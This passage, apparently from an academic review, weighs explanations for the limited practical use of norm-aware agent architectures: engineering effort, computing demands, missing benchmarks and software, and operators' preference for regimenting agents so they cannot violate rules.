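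Recent tools reduce this work. Logical English lets a lawyer read and check the rules without knowing Prolog, and *ShieldAgent* automates the translation into logic. But someone still has to make decisions such as how large a safe gap is.

Computing demands are a weaker explanation. They limit model checking, detailed planning and simulations with thousands of agents, but an agent that only has to apply rules or schedule plans can do so quickly, as the results for defeasible logic and N-2APL show. OASIS ran dozens of BDI agents in real time on 1995 computers, and a laptop was enough to train Alcaraz's simulated taxi. However, Tummala and Inclezan's planner is still too slow for a car that has to replan within a fraction of a second.

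Norm-aware architectures lack shared benchmarks. GeoSense has no published scores and the yogurt plant has no measurements, while the evidence for the junction agent consists of proofs and the evidence for the overtaking program consists of rates of agreement with people. Nobody can tell from these results which architecture would work best on a new problem. Even the two projects on UK junctions don't use a common test. Sartor and Wyner plan to collect measurements that would allow comparisons between approaches, but work from 2025 and 2026 has not yet produced a standard benchmark for deliberate violation. A benchmark might not increase practical use, since a company would still need a problem that these agents solve better than its existing software.

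There is some indirect evidence that software is a problem. When Yan and colleagues looked for a language to extend in 2024, NPL was the only general-purpose normative programming language they knew to be available, although researchers had published several others over the previous two decades. Adam and Gaudou found almost as many BDI architectures as applications, most of them built for a single project. A new user therefore often has to rebuild a design before trying it. But the lack of users could also explain the lack of software, because researchers have little reason to maintain software that nobody uses. Yan and colleagues and the junction researchers have published their code, so others can continue the work.

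The remaining explanation is that operators prefer regimentation. This makes sense when one organisation controls all the agents, because it can remove unwanted options in advance. The designers of OASIS did something similar to save fuel. Many trajectories would have brought an aircraft in on time, but its agent's plans included only those that used the least fuel. Yan and colleagues also observe that most normative architectures prevent violations, so even researchers who represent norms explicitly often choose regimentation.

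Dybalova and colleagues reply that some norms are hard to regiment, such as a motorway speed limit, which would have to be enforced with speed bumps. That is a good argument when the drivers are human, but the manufacturer of a driverless car could limit its speed in software. The manufacturer would then have to decide whether the car may exceed the limit in an emergency, and who would be liable if it did so without good reason. Sartor and Wyner leave the question of liability open, and a manufacturer may well prefer to avoid it by building a car that can never exceed the limit.

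No one in these projects asked operators what they want, so the only evidence for this explanation is what designers have built. Recent work on AI agents also fits this explanation. The shields in *VACS*, for example, prevent an agent from violating its rules. Sartor and Wyner's car and PAVE both allow justified violations, but they still operate only in simulated towns and streets.
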